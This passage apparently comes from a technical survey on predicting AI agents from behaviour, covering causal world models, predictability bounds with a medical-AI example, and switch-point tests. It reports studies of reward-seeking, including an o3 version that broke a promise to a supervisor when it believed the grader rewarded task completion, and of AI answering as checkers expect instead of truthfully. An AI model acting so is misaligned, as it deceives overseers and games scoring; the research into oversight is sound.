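It is less clear whether a response to a prompt counts as a change of policy. A policy is a rule from observations to actions, and a prompt is an observation. A toy mouse trained on many floors, with the slip probability on a display, could go left when the display shows 0.75 without changing its rule. Another objection in the forum discussion was that the modeller chooses where to draw the line between ordinary variables and mechanisms, and that agents capable of reflection can switch policy after a single event. Kenton and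 colleagues answered that a repeated game has a natural division, because whatever stays the same from round to round is a mechanism. For a chatbot, one could treat the facts that hold throughout a conversation as mechanisms and each exchange as a round. The model's policy for that conversation would then be what it does after reading those facts.

Ward and colleagues used prompts this way to test for intention. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. We would expect this if GPT-4 gave the first answer in order to get the user help, although the added sentence may have changed more than whether help was coming.

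More recent experiments separate adapting to a change from finding out about it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied language model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks the agents could solve and changed something a successful solution relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only, but kept the goal and scoring the same. In one version the agent had to discover the change, and in another the instructions stated it but gave no advice on what to do.

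The average success rate of seven models on 140 tasks fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent when nobody told them about the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent. Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. Agents often saw evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause, and the weaker ones tended to repeat commands that had already failed. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so the drop doesn't measure how often an ordinary software update would cause a failure. Training on changed environments improved success on new ones, which suggests that developers can train a model to adapt better without further updates to its weights.

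Two other benchmarks found the same weakness. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after a change in 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes, and one model, GPT-6-Luna, did so in 65.6 per cent. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), models worked out what their tools did but failed to use that knowledge when the tools' effects changed, and longer reasoning did not fix this. An agent that receives a new tool without a description may therefore leave it unused for a whole task, which would be little evidence of what the agent would do if it were told what the tool does.

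A description works only if the model believes it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act on what they think is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores them. If the prompt stated the grader's preferences, a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that implied opposite grader preferences.

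Their early attempts failed because changing one of a model's beliefs also changed another. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences in every set of documents, and swapped those preferences between the two copies. They checked the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four coding tests the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader.

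They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they implied the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, this is evidence that an arrow runs from the grader's scoring rule to the model's policy, and that it grew stronger during training.

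The method assumes that the model has beliefs about graders that the documents can change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) warns that researchers reason circularly if they try to show that an agent has a world model by intervening on that world model and watching the agent adapt. The gap between the two copies is good evidence that what they learned about the grader affects what they do, but weaker evidence that they contain anything like the modeller's diagram.

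Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from one that wants them in order to avoid being retrained. The first condition for a terminal arrow suggests a way to do so. Researchers could add documents implying that nobody uses the scores, then repeat the comparison. A model that wants the scores themselves should still follow the grader, whereas one trying to avoid retraining should stop.

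## A medical AI in conditions where it has never been observed

Højmark and colleagues could change what a model believed and watch what it did next, but a hospital about to use an AI on a new group of patients may have only records of what the AI did with earlier patients. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much one can infer from such records about the AI's choices in conditions where it has never been observed.

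They assume the AI acts as if it had a world model, which is a structural causal model of its decision, its observations, its utility and other relevant variables. They also assume it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under that model. They make no claim about how the AI works inside, so when they write that an AI believes a treatment works 60 per cent of the time, they mean only that its world model gives that probability.

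Grounding connects the world model to the records. An AI is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of every decision match the effects that actually occur there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

Here V stands for all the variables, P_d for their actual distribution when the AI takes decision d, and P̂_d for their distribution in its world model. Reinforcement learning in an environment may make an AI grounded there. If it does, anyone with the records can predict the AI's choice in that environment by calculating which decision does best.

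### Two world models that fit the same records

In the main example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. The records also show each patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, which neither treatment affects. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

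Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result of treatment 0 and then of treatment 1, where a result of 1 means the treatment works. The last two columns show what would happen under the second drug according to two world models, A and B.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Results in the records | Fixed at 1, model A | Fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
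| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, treatment 1 works more often, so a grounded AI prescribes it. With the second drug, an AI with model A still prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but an AI with model B prefers treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. Both models fit the records perfectly, so we can't tell from them which model the AI has.

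Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. These results may not apply to other patients, who may differ in ways that affect both blood pressure and recovery, such as fitness. The second drug gives a blood pressure of 1 to patients of types 2, 3 and 5, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment at that pressure. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing, where two hypotheses about a model can predict identical results in every test but different behaviour elsewhere.

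### When the records rule out a treatment

The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities in the new conditions, according to the AI's world model. An observer who doesn't know that model can still find the smallest gap across all world models consistent with the records.

Treatment 1 works for the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, and the second drug changes nothing for them. At worst, treatment 1 fails for everyone else, so its success rate is at least 0.4. Treatment 0 works for half of the same group, or 20 per cent of all patients. At best, it also works for the other 60 per cent, so its success rate is at most 0.8. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the gap in model B. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 has a success rate of at least 0.2 and treatment 1 has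 one of at most 1.0, so the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both gaps are negative, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if at least one decision is worse than some alternative in every world model that fits the records. They call it strongly predictable if the same decision is best in every such model. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With many, weak predictability may be enough for safety, because the hospital may only need to know that the AI won't choose a particular dangerous treatment.

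Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision d* when someone fixes a variable Z at the value z. If the AI sees nothing about the individual patient and results are either success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), the records rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1

The left side adds the share of patients for whom d works to the share for whom d* fails, counting only patients who already have the value z. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. When the decision doesn't affect Z, the sum can't exceed twice the share of patients who have the value z, so more than half of the observed patients must already have had that value, however different the treatments are. With the success rates above, the share would have to exceed two thirds.

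The full theorem also covers an AI that sees some context c, such as the patient's age. For a decision d, let s_d be the share of patients who have both c and z and for whom d works, f_d the share who have both and for whom it fails, and r_d the share who don't have the value z. The success rate of d is then at least

s_d / (s_d + f_d + r_d)

and that of d* is at most

(s_d* + r_d*) / (s_d* + f_d* + r_d*)

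The records rule out d* if the lower limit for some d exceeds the upper limit for d*. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients have a natural blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. If the AI doesn't see anyone's age, treatment 1 works at least 70 per cent of the time and treatment 0 at most 65 per cent, so the records rule out treatment 0. Now suppose that half of all patients are over 60, that age is unrelated to blood pressure or results, and that the AI sees that a patient is over 60. The lower limit for treatment 1 falls to 54 per cent and the upper limit for treatment 0 rises to 73 per cent, so the records no longer rule out either treatment. The limits widen because the theorem assumes nothing about what causes what, and so allows for world models in which the second drug changes how old people are. An observer who is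 sure that the AI has no such belief can use the original limits of 70 and 65 per cent.

### More environments, and vague warnings

Records from other environments can narrow the gap. Suppose the new patients take the second drug and also follow a diet that fixes their cholesterol. Among ordinary patients, 40 per cent have a blood pressure of 1 and 80 per cent have the right cholesterol. If the two are independent, only 32 per cent have both, which is too few to rule out a treatment. Now suppose the AI is also grounded in a clinic where everyone takes the second drug, so 80 per cent of patients already match the new conditions. If treatment 1 works for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half, then treatment 1 works at least 80 per cent of the time and treatment 0 at most 60 per cent. An observer can therefore rule out treatment 0.

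Bellot and colleagues prove that records from such an experiment never loosen the bounds. For each treatment, the observer can also use the tightest limit that any of the environments gives. Bellot and colleagues state the result for any number of environments, but their proof that the bounds are as tight as possible covers only two environments that together fix all the variables.

Vague information has the opposite effect. Suppose someone tells the AI only that something about blood pressure will be different at the next hospital. The AI might take this to mean that every patient's blood pressure will be the opposite of what it would naturally be. The records don't include any patient's response at the opposite pressure, so they fit a world model in which treatment 1 always fails and treatment 0 always works, and also one in which the reverse is true. The gap can therefore be anything from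 −1 to 1, as it could before anyone had observed the AI. The theorem holds for any grounded AI and any amount of data.

A more specific warning helps a little. If the AI learns that 90 per cent of patients at the next hospital have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 per cent in training, the gap in favour of treatment 1 for those patients is at least −0.55. The bound for treatment 0 remains −1. As the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 approaches 100 per cent, the bounds approach the original −0.4 and −0.8. These figures may understate how predictable the AI is, because the theorem behind them gives only a sufficient condition.

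Behaviour doesn't reveal all of an AI's beliefs, even in the familiar environment. Everitt and colleagues could tell whether the grade predictor was counterfactually fair because they had its causal diagram. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only behaviour can never establish that an AI considers its decision unfair in this sense, or even that it considers the decision nearly fair. An observer can learn slightly more about the AI's beliefs about harm. In the ordinary conditions of the medical example, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40 per cent. The AI may believe that these are the same people, in which case treatment 1 harms 40 per cent of patients compared with treatment 0, or that the groups don't overlap and treatment 1 harms nobody.

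### Looser and tighter assumptions

Real systems are unlikely to have perfectly accurate beliefs, so Bellot and colleagues also consider approximate grounding, where the AI's believed distribution for each treatment can differ from the real one by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. Up to 10 per cent of the probability can then be in the wrong place. The bounds fall to −0.55 for treatment 1 and −0.88 for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by sampling distributions at random, which can miss the worst case. Moving the 10 per cent in the least favourable way gives −0.6 and −0.9.

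An AI may also choose imperfectly. If it reliably notices a difference between two options only when the difference exceeds some λ, an observer can't rule anything out unless the smallest gap exceeds λ. In the clinic example, the smallest gap was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so an AI that overlooks differences of up to 0.25 might still prescribe treatment 0.

It is harder to allow for an AI that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the hospital measures success by a biomarker, but the AI pursues its own notion of health. Whenever the biomarker indicates health, the AI's notion agrees with probability at least α. The gap in favour of a treatment d is then at least

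α P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1

With α = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0. With α = 0, both are −1. The agreement only has to hold in the observed conditions, and the bound allows for any relationship between the two goals elsewhere.

However, this expression can never be positive, so no records could rule out a treatment under this assumption. The assumption covers only cases where the biomarker indicates health. When the biomarker indicates illness, the AI may still count the patient as healthy, so it may believe that the rival treatment always succeeds. If the AI also agreed with the biomarker nine times in ten when the biomarker indicated illness, the bound for treatment 1 would rise to −0.46, and with different records it could be positive. A developer who wants to use the proxy bound therefore needs evidence that the AI recognises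 failures as well as successes.

Assumptions about causes can narrow the range much further. If blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause, patients whose pressure the drug fixes at 1 respond like patients whose pressure is naturally 1. Treatment 1 then works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half, so the gap is exactly 0.5. An AI that believes this will prescribe treatment 1.

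Bellot and colleagues also analyse a weaker assumption, that patients who match on some recorded variable respond the same way whether their blood pressure is natural or fixed. Suppose the variable is fitness, and half of the patients with a natural blood pressure of 1 are fit. Treatment 0 works for three quarters of the fit patients and a quarter of the unfit ones, while treatment 1 works for all of them. The second drug might change how many patients are fit, but the records limit the share to between 20 and 80 per cent. Even at 80 per cent, treatment 0 would work only 65 per cent of the time, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

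| Assumption about the AI | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It is grounded and knows that the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, with beliefs up to 0.1 out | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, with a proxy goal (α = 0.9) | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It is grounded and knows only that 90% of patients have blood pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
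| It is grounded and knows only that something has changed | −1 | −1 |
| It is grounded, knows what the drug does, and believes there is no hidden common cause | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The assumption in the last row has to be true of the AI's world model. A hospital might know from medical research that no hidden cause is at work in its patients, but this helps predict what the AI will do only if the AI believes it too. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI, so that it can update its model.

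### A treatment that nobody has tried

Bellot and colleagues change the conditions in which the AI chooses but not the options available to it, so any conclusion about new options is an inference from their theorems.

A new observation is the easiest case. Suppose the AI can now see each patient's blood pressure before it prescribes. The records already contain blood pressure, treatments and results, so the observer can calculate the best response. When the pressure is 1, treatment 1 works every time and treatment 0 works half the time, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. When the pressure is 0, each treatment works a third of the time, so the AI may prescribe either. For a patient with a blood pressure of 1, the AI's choice is certain when the AI observes the pressure but uncertain when a drug sets it. This calculation still relies on grounding, and an AI that never saw blood pressure in training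 may not have learned how it relates to the results.

New actions are much harder to predict. The theorems require data on the effects of every available decision, so the AI must have tried each one at least occasionally, for example while exploring early in training. If the hospital adds an unused treatment 2, the records contain nothing about its effects, and the AI may believe that it always works, never works, or anything in between. Treatment 1 works 60 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, so the gap in favour of treatment 2 can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4.

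The old records still have some use. Treatment 1 is better than treatment 0 whether or not treatment 2 exists, so the observer can predict that the AI will prescribe treatment 1 or treatment 2. More generally, an option ruled out by the records stays ruled out when a new option is added, as long as the new option doesn't change the effects of the old ones. The observer can't rule out the new option itself unless some old option is certain to achieve the highest possible utility.

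The range shrinks if the new action works only through variables whose effects the AI already knows. Suppose treatment 2 is treatment 1 plus a drug that fixes blood pressure at 1, and the AI believes the drug has no other effect. By the earlier reasoning, the success rate it expects from treatment 2 lies between 0.4 and 1.0, so the difference from treatment 1 alone lies between −0.2 and 0.4. If the AI also believes that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause, it expects a success rate of 1.0 and will prescribe treatment 2. If it has trained on patients who took treatment 1 while something else fixed their blood pressure at 1, its belief about treatment 2 will match their results.

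The payoff of the half setting on Mr Jones's sprinkler was also unknown, but the modeller only had to find out what half watering does. To predict what a trained system would do with a new action, the modeller also has to find out what the system believes the action does. The modeller can't learn this from logs of old behaviour, but may be able to learn it from the description of a new tool that the system receives.

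### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

An observer can't rule out a treatment if even one world model that fits the records favours it, however strange that model is. In model B, treatment 1 fails and treatment 0 works for every patient whose response nobody has seen. Suppose instead that a coin toss settled the AI's belief about each of the six unseen results, two for each of patient types 2, 3 and 5. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, 42 favour treatment 1, 15 are ties and only 7 favour treatment 0. Model B is the most extreme of those 7. A forecaster who had to bet should bet on treatment 1, although an AI's beliefs may not be distributed like coin tosses.

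Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds' lack of probabilities may be a limitation. They contrast their approach with that of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who weight each theory of the environment by its probability given the data. These weights give a usable forecast but depend on how likely each theory seemed before the data were considered. A probability may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to monitor the AI more closely, but the worst case matters more if a wrong choice of treatment could be fatal.

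Another possible objection is that learned systems may not have a consistent world model. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested something close to this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred the model's degree of belief about the case, a single number, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

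For the most capable models, predictions based on this number ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They stayed accurate when the wording of the decision, the subject area or both were new. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed higher confidence to take an action described as a bet than to take the same action, with the same payoffs, described another way.

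These results support the assumption that a capable model's choices follow from stable beliefs. They don't loosen the bounds, because Smolin and Wilder changed how they described the decision and how bad its errors would be, but not how the world worked. Knowing that a model believes a patient has kidney disease doesn't tell us which treatment it would favour if a drug altered the patient's blood pressure. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can shift as it reasons. When they had two models reason about the same case in several different ways, the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. Records from one run may therefore be an imperfect guide to a model's beliefs in the next.

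Other work suggests that some hidden traits are hard to infer in practice as well as in the worst case. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), neural networks inferred agents' goals from their actions with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, but identified their belief systems at most 34 per cent of the time. These belief systems were closer to moral outlooks than to causal models, so the comparison is loose.

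### Asking the AI, or looking inside it

An observer could ask the AI which treatment it would prescribe under the second drug. Smolin and Wilder give some evidence that this could work. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because an AI may not do what it says it will.

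*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, 2026) shows why training an AI to answer truthfully may not solve this. Suppose developers reward a medical AI for correct answers, and their checks are always right during training. An AI that reports its own beliefs gets full reward, and so does one that reports what the checkers would conclude. The two answer differently only where the checkers would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method which judges capable agents by their behaviour alone may produce either kind. The proof doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely, and it covers only questions about the values of variables, while the question about the second drug is about cause and effect. But questions like that one are the hardest to check, because nobody has seen the patients' results.

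Friedl and colleagues also point out that the proxy bound covers only goals that are statistically related to the intended one. Behaviour can also mislead for a separate reason, which is that an AI may learn a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in training but diverges from it afterwards.

Theorems about when agents must have learned a world model don't settle the medical case either. *General agents contain world models* covers only fully observed environments, and the uncertainty here comes entirely from an unobserved cause.

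Researchers can also look for an AI's beliefs in its internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the bounds as one reason to do so in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes that it could see in full. They then trained small networks, called probes, to read its beliefs about the maze from its activations. The probes recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible given what it believed.

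In the same experiments, some mazes had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Both routes had the same expected utility under the model's official goal, so calculating it could not have predicted this preference. In other mazes where the key was useless, three quarters of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model may have learned to collect keys wherever it sees them, because keys usually open something.

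To settle the medical case with probes, researchers would need to find out whether the AI believes that blood pressure and recovery share a hidden cause. This belief is harder to read than a position on a grid, which researchers can check against the real maze when they train a probe. Nobody has observed such a cause, so they would have no similar way to check a probe's reading of the belief.

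## Recovering an agent's causal beliefs from its choices

The hospital in the previous case had only records of its AI's past choices, and no number of these could distinguish model A from model B. Seeing the AI prescribe for a single patient on the second drug would be enough to tell which model it had. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that enough tests of this kind reveal an entire causal model, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities.

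### The point where the AI switches treatment

Suppose a disease has two forms. Treatment 0 cures only form 0, treatment 1 cures only form 1, and nobody can tell which form a patient has. The AI scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants to know p, the probability the AI assigns to form 1 when a drug fixes patients' blood pressure at a high level.

If the AI prescribes treatment 1 to these patients, the hospital learns only that p is at least 0.5. It can find the exact value by mixing in patients whose form it knows. It tells the AI that a share q of the patients on a ward take the drug and that all the others have form 0. Treatment 1 then cures a share qp of the ward, and treatment 0 cures the rest. When q is 0, the AI prescribes treatment 0. The hospital raises q until the AI switches to treatment 1. At that point the AI expects the same from both treatments, so

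qp = 1/2

A switch at q = 0.625 means p is 0.8. If the AI never switches, p is below 0.5, and the hospital can repeat the test with patients who have form 1.

The method works for other scores too. Let K be how much better treatment 0 does among the patients whose form the hospital knows, and let G be how much better the AI expects treatment 1 to do among those on the drug. The AI switches when qG = (1 − q)K, so

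G = K(1 − q)/q

In the example, K is 1 and G is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The hospital has to know the AI's utility to calculate K. If the AI valued curing form 1 twice as much as curing form 0, the same switch at 0.625 would mean p was only 0.53. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. An observer who didn't know the drone's goal could just as well conclude that it had a good map and wanted to cause an accident.

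### From switch points to a causal graph

The hospital now repeats the test with blood pressure fixed at a low level, and again with blood pressure left alone.

| Blood pressure | AI switches at q = | Implied probability of form 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at high | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Fixed at low | 0.833 | 0.60 |
| Left alone | 0.694 | 0.72 |

The first two rows differ, so the AI believes that blood pressure affects the form of the disease. If it believed that the form affects blood pressure, fixing the pressure would not change its beliefs about the form, and the two switch points would be equal. The third row shows how common the AI thinks high blood pressure is. If that share is h, then 0.8h + 0.6(1 − h) = 0.72, so h is 0.6. This calculation assumes that blood pressure and form have no common cause missing from the hospital's list of variables.

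Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes. It recovers the graph and the probabilities for every variable that can affect the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The proof requires the agent to choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions. Each local intervention changes a variable based only on that variable's own value, for instance by fixing, shifting or flipping it, so testers can specify one without knowing the graph.

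The theorem holds for almost all choices of numbers. It fails, for example, when a variable changes how widely the score varies but not its average, because such a variable never affects the best decision. The theorem also requires that no single decision is best in all conditions, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. The treatment example meets this last requirement because prescribing a treatment doesn't change which form of the disease the patient has.

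The theorem assumes that an agent's actions don't affect its surroundings, but most real agents' actions do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to these agents. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a sprinkler controller whose reward depends on how humid it makes the lawn.

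### What imperfect choices reveal

Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the AI's regret is at most 0.05 in every ward. It may then pick the worse treatment when the difference between the two is at most 0.05. With p at 0.8, treatment 1's advantage on the mixed ward is 1.6q − 1, and the AI may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656. A hospital that sees a switch at 0.625 can conclude only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. For patients with low blood pressure, the corresponding range is 0.57 to 0.63.

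These ranges don't overlap, so the hospital can still be sure that the AI's choices depend on an arrow from blood pressure to form. If the regret could be more than about 0.14, the ranges would overlap, and the hospital would have to leave the arrow out. The recovered graph therefore contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones. Richens and Everitt proved that the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered the causal structure much more accurately than guessing would, even from agents with fairly high regret.

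Their theorem measures regret against the real environment, so it recovers the real causal model. An agent with low regret after every change must have roughly correct beliefs. But a forecaster needs to know what the AI believes even when it is wrong. The forecaster can still infer those beliefs from the switch points if the AI does what it believes is best. *General agents contain world models* includes a version of its theorem that makes this assumption and measures the agent's performance according to the agent's own world model. Ceriscioli lists inferring the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as future work.

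### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, studies an agent whose goal changes while its environment stays fixed, the reverse of the setup in the 2024 theorem. The agent can see the full state of its environment and receives instructions, which can be long chains of sub-goals.

Suppose a hospital robot has to push open a stiff door that swings shut each time it opens. Each push works with probability 0.7. The robot is told to press a red or green button and then push ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed green and the door opens more than r times. Its choice of button shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. When r is small it presses green, and as r rises it switches to red. An optimal robot switches at r = 7, the median number of openings. An observer who sees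 this can infer that the robot believes each push works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes and a switch at r = 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

For an imperfect agent, let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a chain, and suppose that the agent's chance of completing any such chain is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to some next state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

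√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Longer chains can make up for any failure rate below 1, so even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it can follow very long chains. But the error can be large relative to P when P is small. An agent can therefore do well and still know little about rare outcomes, which may include the accidents its developers most want to predict.

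If the agent pursues only immediate results, its choices give no information about these probabilities. The proof constructs an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound above gave no guarantee. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to follow longer chains.

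Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many environments. Suppose two features of the environment, such as a patient's temperature and pulse, always change in the same step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether temperature affects pulse or the reverse. It would need to know which affects the other if it could treat the patient with a new drug that acts directly on one of them. Success at many goals is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would use such a drug.

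### Average performance in place of a guarantee

Both theorems assume a limit on how badly the agent does in any of the tested conditions or goals. A trained system may break this assumption by doing well on most of them and terribly on a few. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result that needs only low average regret. The result also covers agents that choose at random between actions, as many trained agents do. It is a selection theorem, which shows that any agent selected for good performance must have some internal property.

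The proof uses the same kind of bet as the door example. With ten pushes and r = 6, green succeeds with probability 0.65 and red with probability 0.35. A robot that presses red a share w of the time lowers its chance of success by a fraction w × 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46w, compared with always pressing green. Low average regret therefore means that the robot rarely gets a clear bet wrong. It may often get nearly even bets wrong, because these mistakes barely lower its chance of success, but such bets make up a smaller share of the total as the number of pushes grows.

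If we count a bet as clear when one side wins at least three quarters of the time, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret

plus a term of order 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts in each bet. An average regret of 0.02 adds 0.03 to this bound however large n is. Longer tests can't remove this part, because an agent that fails completely on a few bets can keep its average regret low.

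Nayebi also considers environments the agent can't fully see. Different hidden processes can then give the same results in every test up to a given length, so testers can't always recover the true process. But the agent must still remember enough to distinguish histories that require clearly different bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 theorem to partly hidden environments.

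### Beliefs about what would have happened

Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge. The first covers what tends to occur together, the second what would happen after an intervention, and the third what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. All these theorems reach the second level. Nayebi proved that even perfect knowledge at the second level doesn't, in general, determine the third.

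In the harm example from the previous case, an AI's bets can reveal how often it expects each treatment to work, but not whether it expects both to work for the same patients, because nobody can try both on one patient at the same time. These two kinds of belief coincide only if the environment involves no chance. A tester who recovered an AI's whole graph could therefore run the graphical tests on it, but might still not know whom the AI believed it was harming.

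### Forecasts beyond the tests

Suppose the medical AI gains the option to raise a patient's blood pressure with the drug and then give treatment 1. By the table above, it expects this to cure 80 per cent of patients, compared with 72 per cent for treatment 1 alone. If the AI believes that the drug has no other effects, the hospital can predict that the AI will use it. The hospital can do this without ever having offered the AI this option, because it has tested all the relevant beliefs. Richens and Everitt proved that a causal model of this kind is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on its variables. An approximate model leads to regret roughly proportional to its errors.

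To make a forecast from this, the hospital has to assume that the AI will use the same beliefs when it gets the option. The theorems show that the AI's choices contain the information in the model, but not that the AI calculates with it. Testers can try only a finite number of wards, and an AI that stored the right treatment for each of them would pass every test. We couldn't predict from those stored treatments what it would do with the drug. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations its goals never test.

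An agent can do well for years with a model that leaves out actions it hasn't tried. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One resets a hidden state by tossing a coin, and the other holds it still while the agent takes another noisy reading. A model needs infinitely many states to predict the readings after every possible sequence of actions, because each further hold makes the estimate of the hidden state more precise. But if a controller never holds more than twice in a row, a small, finite model predicts everything that happens to it. That model would not cover the results if the controller's developers allowed it to hold for longer.

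The hospital can gather some evidence by recovering the model from wards where it changed one variable at a time, then checking whether the model predicts the AI's choices on wards where it changed several. Correct predictions would be evidence that the AI isn't using a stored list of answers, since the list would need an entry for every combination. They would also support a forecast about the drug, which combines things the AI has already handled separately. They would give much less support to a forecast about an option that works through a variable the tests left out, such as kidney function. To trust that forecast, the hospital would need some other reason to think it knew the AI's beliefs.

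In the tests, the AI is also told about every change. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural because real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that announced changes are easier to adapt to, so an agent that copes with unannounced ones needs at least as much causal knowledge. This argument supports the theorem, but a forecaster still has to judge whether the AI will notice a new option. The language model agents that Singh and colleagues tested did much worse when nobody told them what had changed.

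### Looking for the model inside the network

The same post objects to the term "world model" on the grounds that it implies one part of the agent represents the world and the rest consults it, whereas the theorems concern only behaviour. Economists can similarly work out a utility function from a person's bets without supposing that the person has one stored in their head. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its theorem doesn't show what an agent uses its world model for.

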